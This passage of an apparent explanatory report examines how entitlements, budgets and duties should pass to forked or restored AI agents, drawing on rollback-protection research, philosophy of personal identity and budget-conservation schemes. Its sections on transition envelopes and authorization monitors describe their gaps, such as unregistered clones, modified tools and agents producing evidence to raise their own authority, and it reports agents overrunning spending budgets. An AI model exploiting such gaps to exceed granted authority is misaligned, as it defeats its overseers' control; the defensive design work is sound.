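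The crash tests are closer to the duplicated transfer. In each of six cases, a process stopped at a different point in an operation. The runtime passed all six, and the outside service never received more than one request per case. In a separate test with a live model, an agent had to make exactly one partial refund in a simulated customer portal, and the runtime closed and reopened during the task. The agent succeeded in all three runs. Zhang designed both the runtime and the tests, and presents the results as descriptions of these cases, not as estimates of the failure rate in ordinary use.

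### Records that cannot go back

Restored virtual machines had this problem well before AI agents did. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek started a virtual machine twice from one snapshot and used its Firefox browser to visit a different website each time. In all three trials, the browser sent both sites the same secret number, which it should have chosen afresh for each connection. The snapshot had captured the random numbers that Firefox was about to use. If the user moved the mouse far enough after the restart, the numbers differed, because Firefox used mouse movements as a source of randomness. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had earlier suggested that snapshots might cause such failures, but Ristenpart and Yilek demonstrated them in real software.

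The restored browser reused a number that should have been new, whereas the agent paying Bob generated a new identifier when it should have reused the old one. Adding fresh randomness after a restore would fix the browser's problem but not the agent's, because the agent has no record of what it did after the checkpoint.

Encrypting or signing the saved state doesn't provide that record, because an old checkpoint is still genuine. In *Memoir* (2011), Parno, Lorch and colleagues presented what they describe as the first system to fully guarantee state continuity, which means that protected software always continues from its latest state and never from a correct but outdated one.

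A common way to enforce this is with a hardware counter that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains that each time the software saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state as a version number. If the counter is at 8 and somebody loads a state marked 7, the software can tell that the state is out of date.

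Crashes make this harder. If the machine raises the counter to 8 and loses power before saving the new state, its newest saved state is number 7, and the software can't distinguish the crash from a deliberate attempt to load old data. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that some schemes recover by repeating the interrupted operation, which works only if the operation always gives the same output. Language models don't meet that condition. The counter is also normally tied to one machine, so software that moves to another server needs a trusted party to help transfer it.

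*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a close precedent for protecting a budget in this way. Its system analyses private data and saves a state that includes a privacy budget, which limits how much the analyses may reveal about people. If the system went back to an earlier state, it could spend the same budget again. To prevent this, the designers used a group of protected machines that keep agreed copies of the state. They rejected hardware counters as slow, weakly secure and quick to wear out.

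*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) shows how several machines can protect one another from being rolled back to an earlier state. Each machine helps keep the others' counters, so an attacker has to reset all of the participating machines to defeat the protection.

It makes more sense to apply such a counter to the ledger than to the agent itself, where it would reject every old checkpoint, including the ones users want to restore. The purchasing agent could then return to Monday's conversation, while the ledger would still show the $85 spent and the used refund approval. Running the ledger in a protected virtual machine isn't enough to ensure this. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rollbaccine* that ordinary applications on such machines are still vulnerable to someone replacing the disk's contents with an earlier version, so the firm would have to add protection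 against this separately.

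## Which copy inherits the entitlements

Even a ledger that nobody can roll back records only that "the purchasing agent" has $75 left. After the employee's fork, that name could mean A or B, so somebody has to decide which of them, if either, the entry refers to.

### What an entitlement is attached to

The firm gave the $100 limit to "the purchasing agent". The phrase could mean particular code and memory, a running process, a place in a lineage, or whatever the firm recognises as its agent. Before the fork, all four descriptions referred to the same thing, so nobody had to choose between them.

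Code and memory are the easiest to check, using a hash, which is a short string computed from their contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. If A and B are exact copies, their hashes are equal, so a service that accepts any agent with the right hash will accept both. Hashing more of the agent doesn't help, because the extra contents are identical too. Once A and B have each received a new message, their hashes differ, but then neither matches the predecessor's.

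Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it looks different but is still the same ball. A hash tests only whether two things are alike, so it cannot identify which copy is the agent a budget was meant for.

The operating system gives each process its own number, which distinguishes a running process from its copy. But if the firm restarts its server overnight, the process that held the $75 ends, even though nobody meant to cancel the budget. A process can also move to a different branch of the conversation. After `/branch` in Claude Code, the running process is on the new branch, so that branch is the original if we go by the process but the copy if we go by the session identifier.

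Lineage doesn't break the tie either, because A and B descend from the same predecessor.

That leaves the firm to specify which copy it means, which it can do if the copies have separate names. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, a register outside the agents gives every new instance a sequence number it has never used before and records exactly one parent. The scheme computes an agent's identifier from its number, parent, root grant and contents, so agents with identical contents get different identifiers. If the predecessor is number 1, copies A and B might be numbers 2 and 3, both with parent 1. If the firm later replaces A with an exact rebuild of the predecessor, the rebuilt agent becomes number 4, with A as its parent. The register can note that the rebuilt agent's code came from number 1, but that note grants no authority.

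Because each copy has its own number, the ledger can record that B, not A, may spend the $75. The firm still has to decide whether B should have that permission instead of A. The numbers work only if credentials prevent B from sending requests under A's number.

### Four rules for the copies

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about fission, the division of one person into two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity*, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different head. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, each have your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people and you are one. The essay *Bodily Identity* points out that this puzzle follows from simple logic for anything that can divide, so applying it to software doesn't assume that agents are persons.

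One possible rule is that the original keeps everything and the new copy starts with nothing. Copying A changes nothing about A, and the firm has granted nothing new, so B has nothing and total possible spending stays at $100. Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), suggests a more flexible version. It holds that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough and more closely than anything else does. If A crashed permanently, B would become the closest continuer and could take over the $75.

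The rule does not resolve ties. Suppose the firm saves the agent, shuts it down and starts two instances from the saved state on new machines. Neither instance is the original, and on Nozick's theory neither continues it. ClawSouls, a project that develops portable personas for agents, calls this a symmetric fork and considers it the most common kind of fork when people run one persona on several devices.

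Even when it is clear which instance is the original, it may be the wrong one to hold the entitlements. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but the scan damages his heart and he will die within days. The replica has all his drafts and intentions and can finish his book. Similarly, if an agent is copied from a failing server and the original keeps all the entitlements, the budget stays with the instance that is about to stop.

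Another rule lets both copies inherit in full. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) gives the best argument for something like it. Parfit argues that he could survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and the other half were destroyed. If both halves were successfully transplanted into different bodies, each resulting person would be related to him exactly as the sole survivor would have been. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. Similarly, if A's server had failed just after the fork, the firm would presumably have let B carry on with the $75. B is no different when A survives, so by the same reasoning it should get no less.

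There is no good reply to the argument in the case of a public price list, so both copies may as well read it. With money, the firm set aside one sum, so whatever A spends is no longer available to B. The argument wrongly assumes that what B may spend doesn't depend on whether A exists.

The most cautious rule is that neither copy inherits anything until someone authorises it again. An argument by Bernard Williams supports this rule. His 1957 article, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), describes a man called Charles who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, and every claim that historians can check is right. If his brother Robert underwent the same change, they couldn't both be Fawkes, and there would be no reason to choose one over the other. Williams concluded that neither would be Fawkes, and that Charles wouldn't be Fawkes even if he were the only one to change.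 By this reasoning, having its predecessor's memories is never enough to give a copy the predecessor's grant.

Many philosophers prefer a narrower position, the non-branching view, on which a continuer is you if it is the only one, but neither is you if there are two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if copying a brain's state counts as continuity, then someone could end your existence by copying your brain without touching you. Under the same rule, an agent halfway through an urgent order could lose its authority because somebody had started a copy on another machine, so anyone able to copy an agent could disable it. Since some agents fork without being asked, a manager might also receive many reauthorization requests a day and start approving them unread.

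Zhu and Wang still require a fresh authorization, but they remove the gap by handling a fork like a replacement, in a single transaction that gives the copies whatever the authorization allots them. If the transaction fails its checks, the predecessor continues as before.

Finally, the copies could hold the entitlements together. This fits the fact that neither has a better claim, and it leaves the firm's total unchanged. It suits short forks best. Parfit imagines a man who divides his mind during an exam to work on a problem in two ways at once, then reunites it and writes out the better answer. Parfit thinks both series of thoughts are the man's. The employee who forked the purchasing agent to compare two suppliers had a similar plan. But Parfit adds that if the halves stayed apart and developed differently, there would be less and less point in speaking of one person.

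David Lewis's account of fission would date joint holding from before the fork. On his view, there were two people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the operation separated them. A and B would then both have held the budget from the day the firm granted it. But the number of holders in January would depend on how often somebody forks the agent in June, so the firm couldn't know how many agents it was giving $100 to. Even if it knew the number, it wouldn't know whether they had $100 each or $100 between them.

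"Together" is also ambiguous. If either copy may draw on the $75, A can spend it all before B places its first order. If both have to agree, A cannot buy anything if B crashes. And if they share one vote on large orders and disagree, it is unclear how to count the vote. Joint approval therefore needs rules for crashes and disagreements.

### Whether identity settles ownership

Even if someone proved that A is the predecessor and B is not, the firm could still move the $75 to B, perhaps because A is busy. Children likewise inherit from their parents, and a company can transfer a contract to another company. Being the same agent is therefore neither necessary for holding an entitlement nor enough to keep it, since the firm can also withdraw a budget from an agent that hasn't changed.

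Parfit argued more broadly in 1971 that we can separate questions about survival, memory and responsibility from the question of identity they seem to depend on, and answer them directly. After that, he thought, the identity question has no further interest, though we might still decide it "for the sake of neatness". He expected resistance to this only about persons, since nobody, he wrote, thinks that "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer.

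Parfit's argument mainly concerns the reasons a person has to care about the future, and it isn't obvious how far it extends beyond them. Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020) disputes the step from those reasons to moral theory, and Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023) argues that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications. Parfit doesn't regard division as anything like death, because what he thinks matters in survival can be present twice over with nothing lost. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a budget, because the second $75 has to come from somebody. So his argument is a good reason to doubt that identity decides who holds an entitlement, but not a reason to let both copies keep it.

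The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain that Lewis wanted to reconcile the belief that identity matters in survival with the belief that psychological continuity does. Even if he succeeded, appealing to identity wouldn't help the firm choose between A and B, because on his account both were present before the fork.

The firm can break the tie by registering A as the successor and B as a new agent. Williams would object that this choice is arbitrary, since nothing about A and B supports it, and ClawSouls makes a similar remark about calling one instance "primary". The objection is serious for someone hoping to survive an operation, because a clerk's decision about which patient to call by his name shouldn't affect whether he has anything to fear. But the agent can spend the $75 only because the firm decided it could, so the firm can also decide which copy gets the money, even by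 tossing a coin.

Registration works if someone with the right to grant authority makes the choice, the register records it before either copy acts, and the broker enforces it. It can't detect unreported copies. If someone clones the agent's virtual machine without registering the copy, two instances may both identify themselves as number 1. Registration also doesn't prevent bad decisions. A manager who registers both copies with $75 each has approved a possible total of $175, which may be careless but isn't authority inflation.

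ClawSouls proposes that every persona come with a fork policy specifying in advance whether several instances may run at once and how to reconcile them later. A root grant could include a similar policy for each entitlement. For example, the firm might let every copy read the price list, leave the $75 with A, and require a new decision for the refund approval.

### Who has to keep the predecessor's promises

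A fork copies commitments as well as permissions. Suppose that before the fork, the purchasing agent promised a customer that a replacement part would arrive by Friday. Both A and B have the promise in their history. The customer will hold the firm to it, but the firm needs to know which copy should send the part.

| Rule | Who owes the delivery | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | A | A stops, and B has no duty to step in |
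| Both inherit in full | A and B, separately | The customer receives two parts |
| Neither inherits without a new authorization | Neither, until the firm assigns it | Friday passes while the request waits |
| The copies hold everything together | A and B, one delivery between them | Each assumes that the other has sent it |

A copy shouldn't escape a promise just because it isn't the agent that made it. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, discusses a murderer who repents and then divides into Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty had survived, he would have been the murderer. Pummer finds it implausible that Lefty could avoid punishment through what he calls a technicality in the logic of identity. Sebo (2015), in *time slice agency and moral responsibility*, argues that people can be criticisable or liable for past acts even if they are not the same agent over time.

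Pummer mainly asks how much punishment is then due. Suppose the murderer deserved 20 years. If Lefty deserves 20 years when he alone survives, it seems odd that he should deserve less because Righty also survives. Pummer calls this principle the Irrelevance of Others. But by the same reasoning Righty deserves 20 years too, which makes 40 in total, and after ten rounds of division 1,024 people would deserve a total of 20,480 years for one murder. That conflicts with another plausible principle, that division alone can't increase the total punishment deserved. Giving Lefty and Righty ten years each would avoid the increase, but Lefty would then benefit from sheer luck. Pummer rejects that option and leaves open whether people who believe in deserved punishment could accept the multiplication.

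The conflict is easier to resolve for budgets. Copying should not increase the total budget, and it is reasonable for B to have less because A exists.

A and B can both be fully responsible for delivering the part, because the customer needs only one and whichever copy sends it releases the other. They need a shared record showing that the part has been sent. Some duties have to bind every copy in full. If the predecessor promised not to reveal the customer's address, a rule that bound only A would leave B free to reveal it.

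A firm therefore has reason to treat duties and entitlements differently, because duplicating a budget can cost it money and losing track of a promise harms the customer. The firm could leave the $75 with A alone and still require both copies to check that the part goes out. But a duty to send the part is of little use without the money to pay for it, so if A stops while holding the $75, B can only alert the firm.

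### How far a copy may change before its grant lapses

Suppose the firm registers A as the successor. A goes on learning from its work, and after a month it may behave quite differently from the agent the firm approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that installs a software package can from then on do anything the package can do. The agent making the next request may therefore have materially different capabilities from the one that received the grant.

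The strictest response is to tie the grant to an exact hash of the agent's state, so that any change to the state ends the grant. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, observe that this catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. The problem is severe for an agent with memory, because routine work such as reading a single email changes its state and would end its authority.

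Hashing less of the agent makes the rule more practical. Zhu and Wang's test program covers eight items, including the code, the choice of model and the rules for handling memory, but not the conversation. A and B could read different emails for a month and still match, even though something in those emails may have changed what they do. A rule that looks only at the list of tools has the same weakness, and it can also miss an unchanged tool that now calls a different remote service.

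Zhang and Zhang propose to state in advance which kinds of change a grant can survive. They call this the transition envelope. A monitor outside the agent checks each change against it and suspends the grant before the next protected action if the change falls outside, even when that action would have been harmless. They list six kinds of change to watch:

- the model, instructions, skills or memory that control the agent's behaviour;
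- its tools and credentials;
- its helpers;
- the stage of the task;
- outside content, such as a web page, that becomes a lasting influence on the agent;
- the safeguards themselves.

The stage of the task is easy to overlook. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it needs more authority, although its model, software and tools may be identical down to the last bit. A hash of the agent's files would show no change. For the purchasing agent, the three kinds of rule might work like this:

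| Change to the purchasing agent | Exact hash of the whole state | Tool list only | An envelope the firm might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| It corrects a typo in its notes | Grant lapses | Grant survives | Grant survives |
| It saves text from a supplier's website as a standing rule | Grant lapses | Grant survives | Suspended until someone reviews the rule |
| It moves from comparing prices to placing orders | Grant lapses | Grant survives | Survives, if the firm has approved that step |
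| It gains a tool for bank transfers | Grant lapses | Grant lapses | Survives, but transfers need a new grant |

The last row involves a second limit, the effect ceiling, which is the full set of effects the grant can ever allow. The firm fixes it at the start. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority may shrink at any time and may grow if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, such as a record of successful orders. No record of success can raise the ceiling itself, because the agent may have produced the evidence. Only a new grant from the user can do that. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling by changing itself, using a chain in which each set lies within the next:

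effects produced ⊆ effects requested ⊆ authority active now ⊆ ceiling

The monitor enforces the second and third links. The first link holds only if the monitor correctly models what each tool does, and a modified tool may do more than its name suggests. The proof also requires that every protected action pass through the monitor and that the agent can't alter the monitor.

The envelope is more useful than an exact hash for an agent that learns, but someone has to set its limits well. A manipulated agent keeps its grant if the limits are too loose, and the firm is back to constant approvals if they are too tight. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to reduce the interruptions. A relevant change triggers a new evaluation, but the agent's standing authority changes only if the result differs. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how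 often their rule would suspend an agent needlessly or miss a dangerous change.

A firm can also use the envelope to choose an inheritance rule. If it leaves forking off the list of permitted changes, a fork suspends the grant, and neither copy can act until someone authorises it again. If it permits forking, A and B can both stay inside the envelope and below the ceiling. But a grant may also limit the number of protected actions, and Zhang and Zhang's rule for delegation applies that limit to each copy, not to their total. If the predecessor had 100 actions left, A and B could each receive 100. Zhang and Zhang say they have not solved the problem of limiting a whole population of agents.

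## Dividing a budget among the copies

Money is the easiest thing to limit across a population of agents because one rule is enough. When an agent forks, the copies' budgets must add up to no more than the predecessor had left, and the predecessor must lose its own budget. Zhu and Wang apply this rule to every fork, so forking reallocates the firm's money without increasing the total budget.

Suppose the firm divides the purchasing agent's remaining $75 by giving copy A $45 and copy B $30. Including the $25 already spent, total spending can reach at most $25 + $45 + $30 = $100, the same limit as before the fork.

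If the predecessor also kept its $75, total spending could reach $175, even though the two shares add up correctly. If A is the original process continuing, its balance must fall from $75 to $45 when B receives $30. If the predecessor is a separate instance that may still be running, the firm must also fence it so that it can no longer spend.

The firm can divide only uncommitted money. If the predecessor sent a $30 order shortly before the fork and the merchant has not replied, the firm should hold back the $30 and divide the remaining $45 for now, because the order may have gone through.

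### Why repeated forks cannot raise the total

A and B may fork again, and so may their copies. Let G be the root grant, D the money already spent under it, and r₁, …, rₙ the budgets that the n live copies still hold. The claim is that

D + r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ G

holds after any number of purchases and forks. The proof is by induction on the number of events.

- At the start, D is zero and one agent holds G, so the two sides are equal.
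- Suppose the inequality holds and a copy with r dollars left buys something for p dollars. The broker allows this only if p ≤ r. D rises by p and the copy's budget falls by p, so the sum stays the same.
- Suppose the inequality holds and a copy with r dollars left forks. The sum loses r, because the predecessor gives up its budget, and gains the new budgets, which come to at most r. The sum therefore can't rise.

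If one copy passes money to another, its own budget falls by the same amount that the other's rises. No copy can spend more than it holds, so the possible total T never exceeds G unless somebody makes a new grant.

For example, A spends $20 of its $45 and then forks into two copies with $15 and $10. The firm has now spent $45, and the three live copies hold $15, $10 and $30, so the total is still $100. If every copy instead forks for three rounds and divides its money equally, eight copies share $75. Each can have $9.37, with four cents left over. Rounding up to $9.38 would exceed the budget by four cents. When the fork duplicated the counter, the same three rounds raised the possible total to $625.

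*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who co-wrote with Zhu) gives a similar argument for agents that create helpers, which create further helpers. The amount a parent uses plus the amount it passes to its children may not exceed its own budget. Applying this rule from the root downwards keeps the whole tree within the root's budget, however deep the tree grows.

Neither argument assumes that the agents are honest or that anyone knows in advance how many there will be. But both require that all spending go through the broker, that the ledger contain every budget, and that each purchase or fork take effect completely or not at all. These conditions make an unregistered clone less dangerous. If somebody clones A's virtual machine and the clone uses A's credentials, it spends from A's $45 in the ledger, so total spending still stays within the limit.

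### One shared balance or separate shares

The firm could also let both copies draw on the same $75. They could still spend at most $75 in total, but the two arrangements fail in different ways.

| | One shared balance of $75 | $45 for A and $30 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single purchase | $75, by whichever copy asks first | $45 by A or $30 by B |
| Delay | Every purchase waits for the account to answer | A nearby broker can check each share |
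| The account is unreachable | Neither copy can buy anything | Each copy can continue with its own share |
| Both copies order at once | The account must check and debit in one step | The orders don't compete |
| A copy stops | The other can use all the remaining money | Its money is stranded until the firm recovers it |
| A copy wastes money | It can use up everything | It can waste only its own share |

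Separate shares help with delays and outages only if different brokers hold them. Two entries in one ledger on one server become unreachable together.

The delay is small for an agent that takes several seconds to choose a keyboard, though it matters for a website with impatient users. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) reports round trips of 80 to 163 milliseconds between data centres in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe.

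Heavy use of one balance is a bigger problem. In the same study, a central counter rejected an update if another client had changed the counter in the meantime. Half of the operations failed with 100 clients, and 90% failed with 200. A server that handled requests one at a time would avoid most of these conflicts.

An experiment in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) shows how the choice between a shared balance and separate shares can decide whether any work gets done. Three helpers each made one call to a language model at the same time. Each call cost 23 units and the total budget was 60, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

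| How the program handled the budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 60, with a check before the call and a debit after it | 3 | 69 |
| Shared 60, with 31 units reserved before each call | 1 | 23 |
| Three shares of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Three shares of 33, from a budget of 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first version, all three helpers checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so all three checks passed. Reserving money in advance prevented the overspending but let only one helper proceed, because two reservations of 31 exceed 60. Shares of 20 were too small to cover a reservation of 31, so none of the budget was used.

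Each version gave the same result in all 30 of its trials. The trials show the mechanism clearly, but they are closer to one demonstration repeated 30 times than to 30 independent tests, because Khan set the model to vary its output as little as possible.

For a few copies that make occasional purchases, a shared balance with a single-step check is probably the better default, because it doesn't leave money unused in one copy's share when another copy needs it. Separate shares make more sense when copies work offline or make many tiny charges, or when the firm wants to stop one copy from spending money that another needs for its task.

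### Reserving money before spending it

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user receives two items.

To prevent this, each purchasing agent must reserve the right to buy before it places the order. Once the first agent does so, the second has nothing left to reserve. The system must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item.

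If the merchant confirms the order, the reservation becomes a debit, and if the merchant clearly rejects it, the money becomes available again. After a timeout, the money stays reserved, as under Agent libOS's rule for unknown outcomes. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing the agent's permission at that point blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded.

Keeping the reservation also gives some protection when an agent retries with a changed request that lacks the original identifier. Suppose A holds $45 and its $30 keyboard order times out. With $30 reserved, A has only $15 available, so the broker refuses a second $30 keyboard order from another shop. If A held $75, the second order would still go through.

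The cost of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model produces, so it isn't known beforehand. Khan's software reserves a high estimate before the call and releases the difference afterwards. With the default method, the reservation was 2.5 times the actual cost in the median case and 6.2 times on average. Counting the input exactly beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. While a call is in progress, no other copy that shares the balance can use the excess.

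Checking the cost after a call takes less overhead than reserving money beforehand, but it is less strict. Khan compared the software with five existing ways of limiting agents, which either counted steps or checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while the version that reserved money first never did. The runs again varied very little, but Khan's software also never overspent in another 160 runs with more varied output.

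### Moving shares without a central check

The same problem arose earlier in databases. In 1986 Patrick O'Neil proposed the escrow method, in which a transaction sets aside the quantity it may need and leaves the rest available to other transactions. The method also suggests dividing the available quantity among several locations, so that each can approve spending from its own part without checking a central account for every purchase.

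The locations then need a way to transfer money to one another without two of them ever being able to spend the same dollars. In Daniel Barbará and Hector Garcia-Molina's demarcation protocol, the side giving up money lowers its limit first, and the other side raises its limit only after receiving a message confirming this. If the message is lost, some money is idle for a while. If the receiving side raised its limit first, a lost message could leave both sides able to spend the same money.

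Balegas and colleagues developed this approach into a "bounded counter", which treats the distance between a counter and its limit as a stock of rights. For example, a counter at 40 that may not fall below 10 has 30 rights, each allowing a subtraction of one. Each location holds some of the rights, and a table records where they have gone.

Suppose A buys through one broker and B through another, and both brokers keep a copy of the table. The firm first places all $75 with A's broker, which passes $30 to B's broker.

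| Broker | To A's broker | To B's broker | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | $75 | $30 | $0 |
| B's | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A's broker started with $75 and transferred $30 to B's broker. Each broker can approve spending up to the amount it started with plus what it has received, minus what it has transferred and spent. A's broker can therefore approve $75 + $0 − $30 − $0 = $45, and B's can approve $0 + $30 − $0 − $0 = $30.

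A now buys a $30 keyboard. Its broker checks that $45 is enough, writes $30 under "Spent" in its own row, and approves the order without contacting B's broker. A's broker can approve up to $15 more.

Next, A wants a $40 monitor and is $25 short, so its broker asks B's broker for that amount. B's broker writes a $25 transfer in its own row, which leaves it with $5, and sends back the updated table, but the message gets lost.

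| After this event | A can spend | B can spend | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm divides the $75 | $45 | $30 | $0 |
| A buys the keyboard | $15 | $30 | $0 |
| B's broker sends $25 and the message is lost | $15 | $5 | $25 |
| A later copy of the table arrives | $40 | $5 | $0 |
| A buys the monitor | $0 | $5 | $0 |

A's broker has received no reply, so it may ask again. Its request includes the total it has recorded as transferred from B's broker so far, which is zero. B's broker has already transferred $25, so it ignores the request. When the two brokers next exchange tables, each keeps the larger number for every entry, and A's table then includes the transfer. The entries are running totals that never fall, so receiving the same table twice does no harm.

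Only A's broker writes in its own row, so its record includes every dollar it has spent or passed on, but may not include money on the way to it. Its estimate of what it can approve is therefore sometimes too low but never too high, so the brokers together cannot overspend.

Copying would defeat this if the table were part of the agent's state. Suppose A kept its own row and somebody forked A. Both instances would write in the same row, and each would calculate that it had $45 left. If each spent $45, each would enter $45 under "Spent". When they merged their tables by keeping the larger number, the table would show $45 spent instead of $90, so the same rule that makes repeated messages harmless would hide the overspending. The table therefore has to stay outside the agents, and any new copy that needs its own row must start with nothing and receive money by transfer.

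Balegas and colleagues give rows to data centres, which store them durably and process the operations on each counter in sequence. They tested two versions of the bounded counter on the Riak database, with clients in three regions subtracting from a counter that started at 6,000. With Riak's ordinary counters, the clients subtracted too much, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The bounded counters never exceeded the limit. The version that ran on servers added about two milliseconds to an operation under light load. Operations took longer when a region had to fetch rights from elsewhere, which happened more often as the rights ran out.

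To keep transfers rare, a region that runs low requests half the difference between its holdings and another region's. If A's broker had $15 and B's had $30, A's would request $7.50, and both would end up with $22.50. This is sensible for thousands of small charges, but neither copy could then buy a $40 monitor.

If a region fails permanently, the others can use the table to recover its unspent rights. However, the region may have spent some of those rights just before it failed, and the others may not have received its last entries. A firm that recovers a failed broker's share needs that broker's final records. Without them, it should count any part it can't confirm is unspent as spent.

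### Choosing the shares and returning what is left

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each agent a contract that limits its use of resources such as tokens, time and money. An agent can issue contracts to helpers, but the helpers' limits may not add up to more than its own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs and offer three ways of dividing the rest. With $7.50 of the firm's $75 held back, there is $67.50 to distribute:

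- Equal shares give A and B $33.75 each. Ye and Tan recommend these when nobody knows how demanding each task is.
- Shares based on need follow the expected work. If A's task is twice as demanding as B's, A gets $45 and B gets $22.50.
- Negotiated shares follow the agents' own requests, with a maximum so that no agent can claim too much.

Negotiation between the copies is unlikely to help immediately after a fork, because they have the same history and plans and will tend to ask for the same amount. Their needs differ only once somebody gives them different tasks, and that person can set the shares at the same time.

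Equal shares are a reasonable default for exact copies, but each share can be too small to be useful, as in Khan's experiment. A reserve reduces this risk, because the firm can add to a copy's share when that copy finds something worth buying. With a larger reserve, less money sits unused in the copies' shares, but the copies have to make more requests. If the firm held back the whole $75, the copies would have to ask about every purchase, as they do with a shared balance.

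In Ye and Tan's scheme, an agent's unspent money goes back to the reserve when the agent finishes. Suppose A received $45 and B $22.50, and A stops after spending $30. The remaining $15 raises the reserve to $22.50, so B could eventually spend up to $45. The firm has already spent $55, so the most it can spend in total is still $100.

The firm can reclaim A's $15 only once A can no longer spend it and has no outstanding orders. If the firm gives the money to B while A is merely unreachable, both copies may spend it. A copy that finishes normally can close its own account, but the firm has to fence a crashed or disconnected copy (block it from spending) before reclaiming its money.

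Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) that shared 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the rule for dividing budgets. In one trial, though, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The shares added up correctly, but the system could count the tokens used by a model call only after the call ended. A system that divides budgets correctly must therefore also reserve enough tokens for each call. The three agents also had different jobs, so the test provides little evidence about how to divide a budget among exact copies.

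### Preventing duplicate budgets in program code

Khan also tries to stop programmers from duplicating a budget by mistake. The software is written in Rust, a programming language in which a value can have a single owner. When a program passes such a value to another part of the program, the first part can no longer use it. The compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, enforces this and rejects three mistakes:

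- making a second copy of a budget;
- spending from the same budget value twice, instead of spending from the remainder that the first purchase returned;
- dividing a budget into shares and then continuing to use the original.

A program that divides $75 into $45 and $30 will not compile if a later line tries to spend the original $75. This enforces both parts of the conservation rule, that the shares must add up and that the predecessor loses its budget. Khan wrote nine small programs that broke the software's ownership and access rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine.

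In the experiment with three helpers, a correctly written counter with a lock prevented overspending just as well as the Rust version. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

The protection covers only one running program. If somebody clones a virtual machine in which such a program holds $45, each clone has a valid budget of $45 in memory. The compiler can't prevent this because it checked the code before the clones existed. Khan acknowledges that the software doesn't solve the problem of budgets that span several processes, and outlines a central service that would issue reservations to each process. That service would do the job of the firm's ledger and broker.

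The software also relies on the model provider to report costs correctly. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budgets. Comparing the records with actual bills every few calls reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

Firms' financial losses from copying are hard to estimate. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project either offered a budget setting or had a report of excessive costs. Khan used terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 were confirmed cases in which agents overran their budgets, and the rest were mostly requests for spending limits and statements by developers that a limit was missing. In the largest loss, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending.

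None of the catalogue's eight categories is for copied agents, and the catalogue gives no figure for forks. The closest category covers work that an agent delegates to several helpers. It has 11 of the 110 entries, some of which may not be confirmed incidents. A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with Khan about their categories. Khan chose projects partly for their history of cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

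### Signed payment mandates

Budgets become harder to track when the agent buys from other companies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, signed statements of what a user has authorised. If someone disputes a transaction, the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

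Suppose the firm signs a mandate for up to $75 and a fork copies it. A presents it to one shop for a $60 order, and B presents it to another shop for a $70 order. Both shops can verify the signature and both orders are below the limit, but the orders total $130. Fortune describes the more general problem that each company involved in an agent's purchase can verify only the part it sees.

As with the signed refund approval, the signature stays valid after the mandate has been used. To cap the total, a party that sees every purchase has to keep a running balance for the mandate and reserve money before each order goes through. The card issuer or payment service could do this. Records for disputes may help the firm recover its money later, but they don't stop the second order. A mandate therefore limits two copies to a total of $75 only if one of the companies keeps such a balance, and a firm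 should settle this with its payment provider before relying on the signed limit.

Separate mandates for $45 and $30 would not remove the need for a balance, because if A forked again, both of its copies could present the $45 mandate.

### Sharing a budget for risk

The same accounting can apply to the chance of serious harm. Wang sets the shared budget at the largest acceptable probability that a task causes a specified catastrophe. Before any branch of the task takes a dangerous action, a checkpoint outside the agents sets an upper bound on the probability that the action causes the catastrophe and subtracts that bound from the budget.

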